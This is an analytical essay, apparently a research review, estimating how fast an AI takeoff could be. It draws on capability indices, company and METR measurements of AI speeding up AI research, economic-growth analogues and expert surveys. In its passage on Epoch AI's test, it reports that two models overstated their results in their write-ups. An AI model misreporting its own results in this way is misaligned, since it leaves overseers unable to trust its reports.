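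Individual companies' records also suggest that progress sped up because of a change in training method. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, also on LessWrong, separates the ECI trend by company. The 2024 acceleration occurred in OpenAI's models but not in Anthropic's, and it looked industry-wide because OpenAI held the lead. Anthropic's acceleration came in late 2025. Each company sped up once, by about a factor of two, as one would expect if Anthropic adopted large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI. If AI coding agents were the cause, it would be odd for OpenAI to have sped up in 2024, when agents were still poor, and not again when they improved.

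The cause of the increase at Anthropic is still disputed. METR's assessment of the company charted Anthropic's internal version of the index, which was rising by 29 points a year. METR rejected the idea of a single jump with no change in slope. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew the chart in several ways and found that a jump when Mythos arrived, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one, fit the data quite well. On this reading, a larger model caused the jump, and using that model for research may have caused some of the later increase, though the chart alone cannot show how much.

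Mythos represented about six months of progress in two months on Anthropic's index, but was close to trend on Epoch AI's scale. Todd lists four possible explanations for the jump: a fluke, an unusually large training run, the arrival of general skills that improve many tasks at once, or the beginning of a feedback loop. Todd finds the first two most plausible. Mythos cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggests a model about five times as large, and Anthropic couldn't repeat such an increase every two months.

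The table below uses invented figures to show how long the causes can remain indistinguishable. Each column gives the points gained on a capability index after a bend in the trend. In the first case, a new method raises the pace from 6 to 14 points a year for two years, then it drops back to 6. In the second, higher spending raises the pace to 14 and keeps it there. In the third, a feedback loop starts the pace at 10 and raises it by about 38% a year.

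| Years after the bend | Temporary boost | Sustained spending | Feedback loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 14 | 12 |
| 2 | 28 | 28 | 28 |
| 3 | 34 | 42 | 50 |
| 4 | 40 | 56 | 81 |

After one year, the feedback loop is about 2 points behind the other two, and after two years all three have gained the same amount. In mid-2026, Epoch AI's 90% range for the next leading model ran from about 3 points below its trend line to about 5 points above it, so a few new models wouldn't be enough to tell the three apart. The difference is unmistakable by the fourth year, but a fast takeoff could be over by then.

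The causes of capability growth can also overlap. Better models bring in revenue, which developers spend on chips to make still better models. This feedback loop can run even if no AI does any research. Spending has limits that software research may not have, so the same capability curve could lead to very different takeoffs depending on whether it came from this loop or from AI doing software research. Telling the two apart requires separate measurements of computing power, staff and the amount of research that AI is doing, not just more frequent capability scores.

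## Measurements of how much AI already speeds up AI research

Companies and outside evaluators have begun to measure directly how much AI helps the people who build it. Their results range from a slowdown to an eightfold gain. Much of the spread comes from differences in what they measure, because a large gain in one part of the work produces a smaller gain overall.

### From faster coding to faster progress

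Suppose a research project takes 100 hours, half of it coding. If AI makes coding eight times faster, the coding falls from 50 hours to 6.25, while the reading, planning and interpretation still take 50. The project now takes 56.25 hours, so the researcher works about 1.8 times as fast, and even instant coding would only double the speed.

This assumes that every project needs the same mix of code and other work. When code becomes cheap, though, a researcher might test six versions of an idea instead of spending a week deciding which is best. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, allows for this with an elasticity of substitution, σ, between code and everything else:

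U = [c g^(σ−1) + 1 − c]^(1/(σ−1))

Here U is the gain in a researcher's total output, c is the share of time the researcher spent coding before AI, and g is the speed-up in coding. With c at one half and g at 8, an elasticity of zero gives the 1.8 above. At an elasticity of 1, the formula becomes g^c, which gives 2.8.

More productive researchers still need computing power for their experiments. Kwa uses a rough rule from Ryan Greenblatt that the pace of research rises with labour to the power 0.55 and with compute to the power 0.45. If compute stays fixed, making researchers 1.8 times as productive raises the pace by a factor of only 1.4. AI models also improve because companies train them on more chips, and faster research does not speed up that part of progress. The last row of this illustrative table assumes that extra training compute accounts for half of all progress.

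| Gain in | Fixed mix of work (σ = 0) | Code partly replaces other work (σ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Coding speed | 8 | 8 |
| Output per researcher | 1.8 | 2.8 |
| Pace of software progress | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Pace of AI progress overall | 1.2 | 1.4 |

The table leaves out any help AI gives with work other than coding. If AI also made that work 1.3 times as fast, the 2.8 would become 3.2.

### Controlled trials

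A randomised trial is the cleanest way to measure a speed-up, because it randomly assigns which tasks a person does with AI. METR ran one in early 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers, who worked on 246 tasks in software projects they knew well. Tasks took 19% longer when METR allowed AI. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%.

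The slowdown is weak evidence about the tools of late 2026, which can work alone for hours. The developers also overestimated their speed with AI by a factor of about 1.5. That error remains more relevant, because many later estimates depend on asking people how much AI helps them.

According to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025), a longer replication was under way. In results METR published in February 2026, developers from the original trial took about 18% less time with AI, and new recruits about 4% less, but both margins of error included zero. METR regarded the data as a poor guide to the true effect because developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those who took part said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI.

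Randomisation cannot correct for this, because it happens only after a developer has submitted a task. Suppose AI would halve the time needed for half of a developer's tasks and save no time on the rest. If the developer submits only the tasks on which AI saves no time, METR will measure no speed-up. This kind of selection probably made the measured speed-up too small. Developers who ran several agents at once also found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

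So the most rigorous method stopped working at about the time the effect became large. No later trial has replaced it, and the evidence since then comes mainly from company records, surveys and tests of the models.

### Code and surveys at Anthropic

In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. As of May, Claude, the company's AI model, wrote more than 80% of the merged code. Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain.

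In the 100-hour example, a researcher who codes eight times as fast finishes 1.8 times as many projects and therefore writes only 1.8 times as much code. Even instant coding would only double the amount. Since Anthropic's engineers now write eight times as much code, either the mix of their work must have changed or a line of code must be worth less than before.

Kwa works backwards from the eightfold increase in code output. If code is a poor substitute for other work (an elasticity of 0.5), people would cut coding to 17% of their time, and AI would have to make coding 23 times as fast. If it is a good substitute (an elasticity of 2), they would spend 83% of their time coding, and AI would have to make it only 4.8 times as fast. Yet total output grows by almost the same factor in both cases, 2.75 and 2.91. This is partly a coincidence, because the elasticity has almost no effect on the result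 when code output grows by a factor near e² (about 7.4), which is close to 8.

Other assumptions affect the estimate more. AI probably helps less with critical code than with routine code, and allowing for that lowers the gain to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI may also use more lines to do the same job. In METR's 2025 trial, the ten developers with data for both conditions added between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. Dividing Anthropic's output by 1.83, Kwa's rough central figure, lowers the gain to between 1.8 and 2.1. Some of the code may hardly matter, such as a METR tool that diagrams how a project's tasks depend on one another. Kwa estimates a gain of about 2.5 from coding agents alone, though some colleagues at METR disagree.

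Anthropic's staff reported a larger gain. In March 2026 the company polled 130 people on its research teams. The median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower. A previous survey, for the earlier Claude Opus 4.5, found a median of 2x and a mean above 3x among heavy users. In *wunan's shortform*, wunan discusses that survey with some disbelief.

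Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes the figure of four and offers a low-confidence guess of about 1.55. One reason to doubt the survey is that Anthropic said in April that AI was "well short" of causing a sustained doubling in the overall pace of research. Under Greenblatt's rule, a true fourfold gain would have slightly more than doubled that pace. If the staff overstated their gains by the same factor as the developers in METR's 2025 trial, the fourfold answer would shrink to about 2.7, though people who use AI all day may estimate their gains more accurately.

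In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and concluded that its staff survey provided little evidence about risk. The sample was small, the questions were coarse, and their framing could have influenced the answers. In its own larger survey of AI users, METR tried to fix one problem by asking separately about speed and value. These can differ because people with AI take on extra tasks that it does quickly but that weren't worth doing before, so the speed-up on their current tasks can exceed the gain in useful work (METR, 2026). For example, Claude made more than 800 fixes at Anthropic in April 2026 that greatly reduced one class of errors. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them. Anthropic lists the fixes among work that would not have happened without AI, so although they were useful, they did not save anyone four years.

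### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that by mid-August, agents were running for 3.1 standard working days for every day of human labour in the research organisation. The number of experiments per active experimenter was the highest since records began in January 2025. OpenAI cautions that its computing power had also grown a lot, and that the overall pace of progress probably won't increase as much as these measures. High-level planning still made up a minimal share of the agents' output.

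Success rates measure useful work more closely than hours or tokens do. In October, agents working unaided completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). The results were uneven, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026). Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of those that involved complex code for running finished models.

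Suppose a task takes a person three hours, checking an AI agent's work takes half an hour, and the person redoes the whole task whenever the agent fails. At a success rate of 23%, the average task takes 2.8 hours, a speed-up of only 1.07 times. At 46%, it takes 2.1 hours, a speed-up of 1.4 times. The benefit can therefore grow suddenly even if success rates rise steadily, because the early gains mostly offset the time spent checking.

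The calculation ignores partial help, which is common. In OpenAI's September data, people stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. An AI classifier judged which tasks succeeded. Researchers chose which tasks to delegate, so success rates also reflect what they thought the agents could handle.

Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) reported that AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company's internal capability index rose at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which Google DeepMind attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

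AI could be contributing to research progress even if the index is steady. Under Jones's law, a steady pace requires growing research effort, and AI labour could be supplying some of that growth. If so, progress would have slowed without AI. Google DeepMind's flat trend and the large gain reported at Anthropic can both be accurate, because Google DeepMind compared the present with its own past, while Anthropic polled staff by asking them to imagine the present without AI.

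In *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 29 November), Koray Kavukcuoglu called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's recent gains. Google DeepMind released four models in the seven weeks to 18 November, so something may have changed after the October finding. But Kavukcuoglu gave no measurement, and a lab can release models more often without making faster progress. The October data are stronger evidence for the period they cover.

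### Tests of research ability

If people still choose the direction of research, their time will limit progress however fast AI writes code. Several tests therefore measure how well AI does the parts of research that require judgment.

Jaffe and Sherburn's *TasteVal* (October 2026) separates choosing experiments from carrying them out. On eight open-ended AI research tasks, a model or a human expert designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, while the same coding agent ran them. Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task by any of 24 experts. The efficiency of the best models had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

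This result also matters for the compute bottleneck, because getting 2.3 times as much from each chip is like having 2.3 times as many chips for experiments. Under Greenblatt's rule, that would raise the pace of research by about 45% even if nobody worked any faster. It is uncertain whether the gain would hold in experiments near the size of a company's best model.

Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, published the same month, tested models on a harder task: inventing a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better, but they had prior knowledge of the method and still didn't fully solve the task.

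The two tests measure different skills. A model can do well on TasteVal by choosing informative experiments for a question someone else has posed. Epoch AI's test required a new idea that worked, and choosing experiments efficiently helps little if none of the ideas is good enough. The tests also used different models, and the ones that failed to match the human method were older than Opus 5.5. With efficiency doubling every three months, even a small difference in release dates could matter.

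Anthropic's results show a similar division. In one test, a model rewrites the code that trains a small AI to make that code run faster. The average speed-up rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. The goal and the scoring method are fixed in advance, so the model can keep trying until its score improves.

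A more open-ended project tested whether a weak model could reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers spent about a week on it and closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's potential. Claude agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of agent time and about $18,000 of computing power. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the agents' result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

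Anthropic also tested models' judgment in ordinary research work. It found 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken an unhelpful detour, and had several models propose a next step. A separate Claude, shown how each session ended, rated Opus 4.5's suggestion above the human's choice 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time. Because Anthropic picked moments when the human had gone wrong, these figures show improvement between models but not that Mythos Preview has better judgment than the researchers.

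### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Success on tests and faster coding affect takeoff only if they make the finished models improve faster. METR tried to measure that improvement directly. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks from August to October 2026. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal records of benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for free for the work.

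METR estimated that the pace of progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled compared with March 2024 to October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main measurement came from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the same scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

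When METR included models from other developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic may have understated the scores of its earlier models, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than competitors' models.

METR estimated that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, but called this estimate substantially uncertain. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought that factors other than AI had probably influenced the first part of the acceleration, in late 2025. AI could not yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training. Lorica adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

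The 80% share converts METR's comparison with the past into a comparison with what today's pace would be without AI. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would be 1.2 times the old one, so AI multiplies progress by 2/1.2, or about 1.7. Applying the same share to METR's figures of 1.3 and 3 gives factors of 1.2 and 2.1.

These numbers are hard to reconcile with the estimates from code. If half of the earlier progress came from extra training compute, and that half has not sped up, software progress must be three times as fast for total progress to be twice as fast. Under Greenblatt's rule, researchers would need to be about seven times as productive, far above Kwa's 2.5. The lower figure of 1.4 fits much better, because it would require software progress to be 1.8 times as fast and researchers to be just under three times as productive.

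The larger figure has several possible explanations. AI could be saving computing power by choosing better experiments, as it did in *TasteVal*, or helping with much more than code. Some of the acceleration may come from other causes, such as new training methods. Scores on well-specified tasks, which suit current training methods, may also have risen faster than general ability. We would need the details that Anthropic removed before publication to decide between these explanations, including estimates of algorithmic progress and descriptions of bottlenecks. METR says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations even for those who saw it.

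Lorica notes that METR also could not freely use Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between safety and capabilities research before METR had reached any conclusion. METR disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed the member's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access in the future if it criticised a company's redactions.

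Anthropic's own estimate was close to METR's, although its public wording suggested otherwise. In August the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of the same report gave a central estimate just below 2 and said that exceeding 2 was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) therefore found it plausible that models from mid-July had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

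The current speedup of AI research, a factor of between about 1.2 and 2.1, helps to set the starting pace of takeoff, but not the value of r. METR has measured this speedup at only one company and for one period. Repeating the assessment with the same method a year later would reveal more about takeoff speed than a more precise estimate for October 2026.

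## Economic growth and past technologies as analogues

Climate scientists could use the last ice age as evidence because many of today's feedbacks also operated then, under different conditions. The nearest equivalents for AI takeoff are past periods in which progress may have accelerated further progress, and technologies with good records of how much research each advance took. None of them involved automated researchers, so each is informative only if some part of it resembles AI research.

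### More people, more ideas

Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, explained a million years of population growth with two assumptions. The first is that each person has the same chance of inventing something that everyone can then use, so twice as many people produce twice as many ideas. The second, from the economist Thomas Malthus, is that for most of history, when better technology raised incomes, population grew until incomes fell back to subsistence.

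If land receives a share s of output, 1% better technology can support (1/s)% more people. With s at one third, that is 3%. The growth rate of technology is proportional to population, p, so

growth rate of p = constant × p

A population twice as large therefore has twice the growth rate. Such growth reaches infinity at a finite date, as it does in the simplest model of AI research when r is above 1.

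Kremer compared the prediction with 37 estimates of world population and its growth. There were about 4 million people in 10,000 BC, 170 million in AD 1 and 3 billion in 1960. Growth averaged 0.037% a year between 10,000 BC and AD 1 and reached 2% a year in the 1960s. A straight line relating growth to population explained 92% of the variation. Any two quantities that both rise over time will look related, so Kremer also compared societies that had no contact with one another. Those with more land, and so more people at the start, developed technology faster.

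This may not carry over to AI, because better technology probably increases the number of researchers less strongly than it once increased the number of people. With a fixed stock of chips, software that is 1% more efficient runs 1% more automated researchers, not 3% more. Kremer also worked out the model with Jones's law, in which population growth is proportional to p^(θ − sβ). That exponent is positive whenever r is above s, so growth could accelerate with an r of just over one third. In a version that includes capital, land's share might be only a tenth, and an r of just over 0.1 would be enough. Software progress needs an r above 1 to accelerate. The long acceleration of population is evidence that such feedback loops can exist, which counts a little against the slowest takeoffs, but it could have happened with returns too low to sustain an AI loop.

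### Extrapolating the acceleration

Kremer's curve is smooth, but Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, divides history into a few periods of steady exponential growth, each much faster than the last. In Hanson's preferred fit, the world economy doubled every 224,000 years under hunting and every 909 years under farming, and it is approaching a doubling every 6.3 years under industry. If the next transition speeds up growth by as much as an earlier one did, the economy will double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. The abstract of a later version by Hanson gives a doubling time of days.

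The next doubling time from Hanson's preferred fit looks far more precise than it is, because it rests on only three past transitions, one of them from the evolution of animal brains to the spread of human hunters. Another fit in the same paper, which splits the industrial era in two, matches the data almost as well and puts the next doubling time anywhere from about 2.6 weeks to four years. The preferred fit also predicted that growth would speed up during this century. In 2000 Hanson estimated the current doubling time at roughly 15 years, but the doubling that ended in 2019 took 19 years.

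Hanson's extrapolation is relevant to the fast end of the range. If AI starts a new mode of growth and new modes resemble old ones, we have no historical reason to rule out an economy that doubles in weeks. Both conditions are assumptions, and the forecast is for world output, which could lag well behind AI capabilities.

*Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020) models economic growth as a smooth acceleration with random shocks, so that a plague or a run of inventions affects everything that follows. Fitted to world output from 10,000 BC to 2019, the model gives a median date of 2047 for output to become infinite, with a 95% range of 16 years either side. Roodman does not expect output to become infinite and interprets the result as a sign that the economy is unstable. Roodman considers AI the most plausible cause of another economic explosion.

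Roodman also tested the model by fitting it only to data from before a given date and then forecasting the next value. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile of the forecasts, and all four values since 1990 were low relative to the forecasts. The industrial revolution was too abrupt for the model, and recent growth has been too slow and steady. The 16-year margin doesn't account for the possibility that the equation is wrong, so it is much too narrow to use as a bound.

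Earlier extrapolations have fared badly. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* shows that the projected date of infinite output depends heavily on the period chosen. Extrapolating growth from about AD 1 to 500 gives a date between 1700 and 2000, growth from 500 to 1000 gives about 2100, and growth from 1300 to 1950 gives the late twentieth century. In 1960 the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and colleagues calculated, presumably as a joke, that world population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. Population growth began to slow within a decade.

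### Weak data and a broken loop

These studies are not independent, because they draw on much of the same historical data. Kremer took most population figures between 10,000 BC and 1900 from the historians Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who admitted half-jokingly that some of their numbers were guesses. Hanson used a series of world output that the economist Brad De Long had derived from population estimates, including McEvedy and Jones's. Roodman's series starts with the same population of 4 million and assigns each person a subsistence income of $400 a year. For most of history, the output estimates are therefore little more than population estimates in different units.

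Kremer argued that random errors in the data would hide the pattern rather than create it. If historians underestimate the population at one date, growth up to the next date looks too fast, so a small population appears to go with rapid growth, the opposite of the pattern. A shared bias would be more serious, because if historians had filled gaps by assuming smooth acceleration, Kremer would have recovered their assumption. As far as Kremer could tell, McEvedy and Jones had instead expected bursts of growth followed by plateaus.

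Ben Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* presents the strongest challenge to a smooth acceleration, drawing on radiocarbon evidence that farming brought separate accelerations in different regions. In the discussion under the post, Garfinkel suggests that growth within each era may have followed no simple pattern. Roodman replied there that growth may well have come in episodes, and that the data are so bad that elaborate statistics may add little to verbal argument. But Roodman also pointed out that acceleration doesn't require the growth rate to be proportional to the size of the economy, as it is in Kremer's model. In Roodman's own fit, the growth rate is proportional to output to the power of about 0.55, and any power above zero eventually sends output to infinity.

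The 2047 date is also sensitive to the growth rate used. The time left before the asymptote is 1 divided by the product of that exponent and the current growth rate. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, which is about 3.6% a year, so the formula gives roughly 50 years instead of 28. The earlier date depends on the economy growing as fast as the model predicts for its size, but actual growth has been slower.

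The acceleration ended in the twentieth century. World population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since halved. In Kremer's fuller model, this happens because incomes rise once technology improves faster than population can grow, and richer people have fewer children. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) dates the break to about 1880, after which higher output no longer led to a larger population. Output per person in the United States has grown at about 2% a year since then.

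Davidson argues that AI could restore the loop. If AI systems can do the work of both ordinary employees and researchers, more output pays for more AI, which produces more ideas and more output. Growth of more than 30% a year would then be plausible this century, though far from certain. This requires AI to replace people in nearly all kinds of work, and companies to keep spending their income on AI as reliably as people once had more children when they had more food. The loop originally broke because of a change in behaviour that could not be seen in earlier growth figures, and extrapolations to a fast takeoff could fail for the same kind of reason.

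Lower fertility explains why the number of potential inventors stopped accelerating, but not why growth stayed at only 2% while the number of professional researchers rose quickly. Ideas must also have become harder to find, and AI researchers would face the same difficulty.

### Research productivity in other fields

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Bloom, Jones and colleagues measured research productivity as the growth rate of a technology divided by the number of people working on it. Their best-known example is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. According to The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017), research productivity in the chip industry fell by 6.8% a year.

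The chip data imply a very high r, even though falling research productivity sounds like bad news for an intelligence explosion. If chip density doubled every two years, it grew at about 35% a year. To maintain that pace while productivity fell by 6.8% a year, the research workforce had to grow by about 6.8% a year. Dividing 35 by 6.8 gives an r of about 5, meaning that each doubling of research effort produced about five doublings of density. This is a rough calculation from the growth rates, and Bloom and colleagues do not report it.

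Estimates of r for the US economy as a whole are very different. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) uses Bloom and colleagues' data on total factor productivity, which is output for a given amount of labour and capital. Productivity grew by 1.41% a year between 1948 and 2014, while research effort grew by 5.15% a year, which gives an r of 0.27. Bloom and colleagues' own estimate corresponds to 0.32, and a more elaborate statistical fit by Erdil and colleagues gives 0.25.

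The table sets these beside Epoch AI's central estimates for several kinds of software.

| Field | What improved | r |
|---|---|---|
| US economy | Output for given labour and capital | 0.25–0.32 |
| Computer chess | Computing needed for a given playing strength | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | Efficiency of solving methods | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | Computing needed for a given accuracy | 1.4 |
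| Game-playing AI | Data needed for a given skill | 1.6 |
| Logic puzzles | Efficiency of solving programs | 3.5 |
| Computer chips | Transistors per chip | About 5 |

As a rough illustration, suppose these seven were a random sample and AI software were another field of the same kind. The geometric mean of r is 1.4, and about two thirds of such fields would have an r between 0.6 and 3.5. That slightly favours acceleration but doesn't narrow the range much at either end. In fact, the sample is not random, because Bloom and colleagues could include only technologies for which they could match progress to the research behind it. For example, they gave up on the falling price of light because it depended on work on generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs, among other things.

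The value of r also depends on what counts as output. If a technology's usefulness rises only with the square root of its efficiency, measuring usefulness instead of efficiency halves r. The threshold of 1 for software applies only if A is the quantity that determines how many automated researchers a company can run. Productivity in the whole economy is not that quantity, so an r of 0.3 there does not imply that an AI loop would fade. Transistor density comes closer, but more transistors don't translate directly into more researchers.

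Even the estimates for AI software have this problem. Chan and colleagues point out that these estimates measure the computing power needed to train a model. The size of an automated workforce depends more directly on the computing power needed to run a model, and nobody knows whether research reduces both at similar rates.

Research effort is also hard to measure. Nintil, a blog that examines the chip result, notes that research productivity falls much more steeply when Bloom and colleagues count only Intel, or only Intel and AMD. Part of the decline could therefore reflect one company's troubles rather than the difficulty of the subject. In data for the whole US economy, Erdil and colleagues did not find a statistically significant effect of research effort on productivity (p = 0.13). Both series rose so steadily that 67 years of data were worth only about three independent observations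 for estimating θ and β separately. The data give a more precise estimate of their ratio, but only if one assumes that research drives productivity.

Returns to research can also change as a field matures. For breast cancer, Bloom and colleagues compared years of life saved with the number of clinical trials. Each trial published in the mid-1980s corresponded to about 16 years of life saved per 100,000 people, but by 2006 this had fallen to less than one. Research productivity had risen in the decade before that decline. AI research might still be in an early phase of rising productivity, or it might recently have left one, and in either case its past returns would be a poor guide to takeoff.

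*From AGI to ASI* (2026) accepts that AI research is probably getting harder but suggests that this may be "only a minor friction" once AI can do research. This is premature, because whether automation speeds up progress for long still depends on r. Automation can provide a large increase in research effort at once, which would speed up progress for a while at any value of r.

### Computer chess and sudden jumps

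The chess estimate comes from Stockfish, a free program with unusually good records. Erdil and colleagues used 255 measurements of its playing strength between 2013 and 2024. They measured research effort by the number of test games that volunteers' computers completed each day. The best fit has a θ of 0.39 and a β of 0.48, which gives an r of 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15. The threshold of 1 is only slightly more than one standard error away, so even these data don't show whether r for chess is above or below it.

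Chess is a guide to AI only if automated tests are also the main input to AI research. This assumption may be more accurate than those behind most analogues, since AI companies also improve their systems by running large numbers of experiments. But Stockfish's developers could measure success by games won, and AI research has no single score like that.

*GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's economic model of automation, uses a default r of 1.25 for software, taken from earlier work by Erdil and colleagues on chess, image recognition and similar fields. Its forecasts therefore aren't separate evidence that r is above 1.

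Stockfish also improved abruptly in 2020, when its developers began using a small neural network to judge positions. The model that Erdil and colleagues fitted allows for jumps but rarely produced one that large. The idea of using a neural network came from outside the project, so the count of tests leaves out much of the research behind it. This makes r look higher than it would for a field that had to find all its own ideas.

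People disagree about how often other technologies jump ahead of trend. In the discussion under Garfinkel's post, one participant says that chips, batteries, farming and manufacturing have all improved fairly steadily over decades. Another thinks such trends are made up of many S-shaped curves, with fast progress on each new method followed by a plateau. These views are compatible, since a broad average can rise smoothly while its parts move in jumps. If AI capability depends on a few methods rather than being a broad average of many, a single discovery could take AI much of the way from one capability level to another, and a steady past trend would be a poor upper bound on takeoff speed.

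A jump in one sector may also not show up as a jump in world output. In an example from the same discussion, an automated sector doubles every year or two. When it makes up 10% of the economy, it adds about 5 percentage points to annual growth, and a year or two later it adds 10. World output would accelerate gradually, even though the automated sector had been growing rapidly all along.

### Tasks that resist automation

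While chip density grew by about 35% a year, US productivity grew by 1.4%. One reason may be that an economy needs many kinds of work, and better chips help with only some of them. The economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti similarly argue that, with AI, the tasks hardest to automate hold back growth.

Suppose AI takes over tasks that initially make up 90% of an economy's costs, people still do the other 10%, and the elasticity of substitution between the two is 0.5. If AI becomes ten times as productive at its tasks, total output rises to 5.3 times its original level. If it becomes a hundred times as productive, output rises to 9.2 times that level, and no further improvement in AI's productivity at those tasks can raise it above ten times. As automated work becomes abundant, further growth in output depends almost entirely on improving the work that people still do.

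The bottleneck in this example limits the total gain more than the speed. A tenfold increase allows almost nine years of growth at 30% a year, a rate Davidson would call explosive. The limit rises if AI learns more of the remaining tasks, and it disappears if AI can do all of them.

The argument constrains the fast end of the range, especially if one defines takeoff by world output, as Christiano does. It constrains takeoff in AI capabilities less, because a shortage of nurses or builders needn't slow software research. The only bottlenecks that matter there are the hard-to-automate tasks within AI research and the supply of chips and experiments. To apply the argument to capabilities, one has to show that AI will remain unable to do some essential part of AI research, and one can't infer that from the record of other industries.

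### From apes to humans

Human evolution is the only process known to have produced human-level general intelligence. Humans and chimpanzees share an ancestor from several million years ago, which is recent by evolutionary standards. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and a chimpanzee's about 28 billion, yet only humans have built cities and gone to the Moon. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky takes this as evidence that modest improvements to a mind can greatly increase its abilities, and that AI could make a similar leap.

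The inference holds only if AI developers are in a similar position to evolution, and Christiano doubts that they are. Evolution selected animals for survival and reproduction, not for the ability to build a civilisation, so a small change in selection pressure could produce abilities that had been within easy reach all along. AI companies already look for useful abilities, so they are less likely to miss such a large gain. Culture also complicates the comparison, because much of the difference between humans and chimpanzees comes from knowledge that people accumulated over thousands of generations, while language models start by learning from much of that knowledge.

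Selection bias also makes the human case poor evidence of how often leaps in intelligence occur. Only an intelligent species could ask how intelligence arose, so we would find a successful leap in our own ancestry even if such leaps were extremely rare. Other animals that evolved complex learning separately are better evidence, because our existence doesn't depend on them, but none of them reached human-level intelligence. The human case therefore leaves a very abrupt takeoff possible but doesn't make it probable. Because evolution works over generations, we also can't use the human case to estimate how many months or years an AI company would need to make the equivalent step.

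## Expert forecasts of acceleration

Most surveys of AI experts ask when AI will reach some level of ability, and only a few ask how quickly it would improve from there. The answers are already probabilities, but they are harder to combine with other evidence than this suggests. They vary with the wording of the question, and experts base them partly on the same trends and models that make up the other streams of evidence.

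### The AI Impacts surveys

In October 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed people who had recently published at six leading AI conferences and journals, and received 2,778 responses, a response rate of 15%. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that 299 of the respondents answered a question about an intelligence explosion. The question presented the argument that if AI does nearly all research and development, technological progress will accelerate, and this feedback loop could make progress more than ten times as fast in less than five years. Respondents rated how likely the argument was to be "broadly correct".

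Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) overstated the survey result in *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?* by writing that 53% of respondents thought an explosion was at least 50% likely. The table shows the full breakdown from AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) alongside the 2016 answers from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017).

| Chance that the argument is broadly correct | 2016 | 2023 |
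|---|---|---|
| 81–100% | 12% | 9% |
| 61–80% | 17% | 20% |
| 41–60% | 21% | 24% |
| 21–40% | 24% | 24% |
| 0–20% | 26% | 23% |

The 53% figure for 2023 combines the top three answers, so it includes people who meant 45%. Only 29% chose an answer clearly above even odds. The argument is also only that the loop "could" have this effect, so a respondent could agree with it while expecting slower progress.

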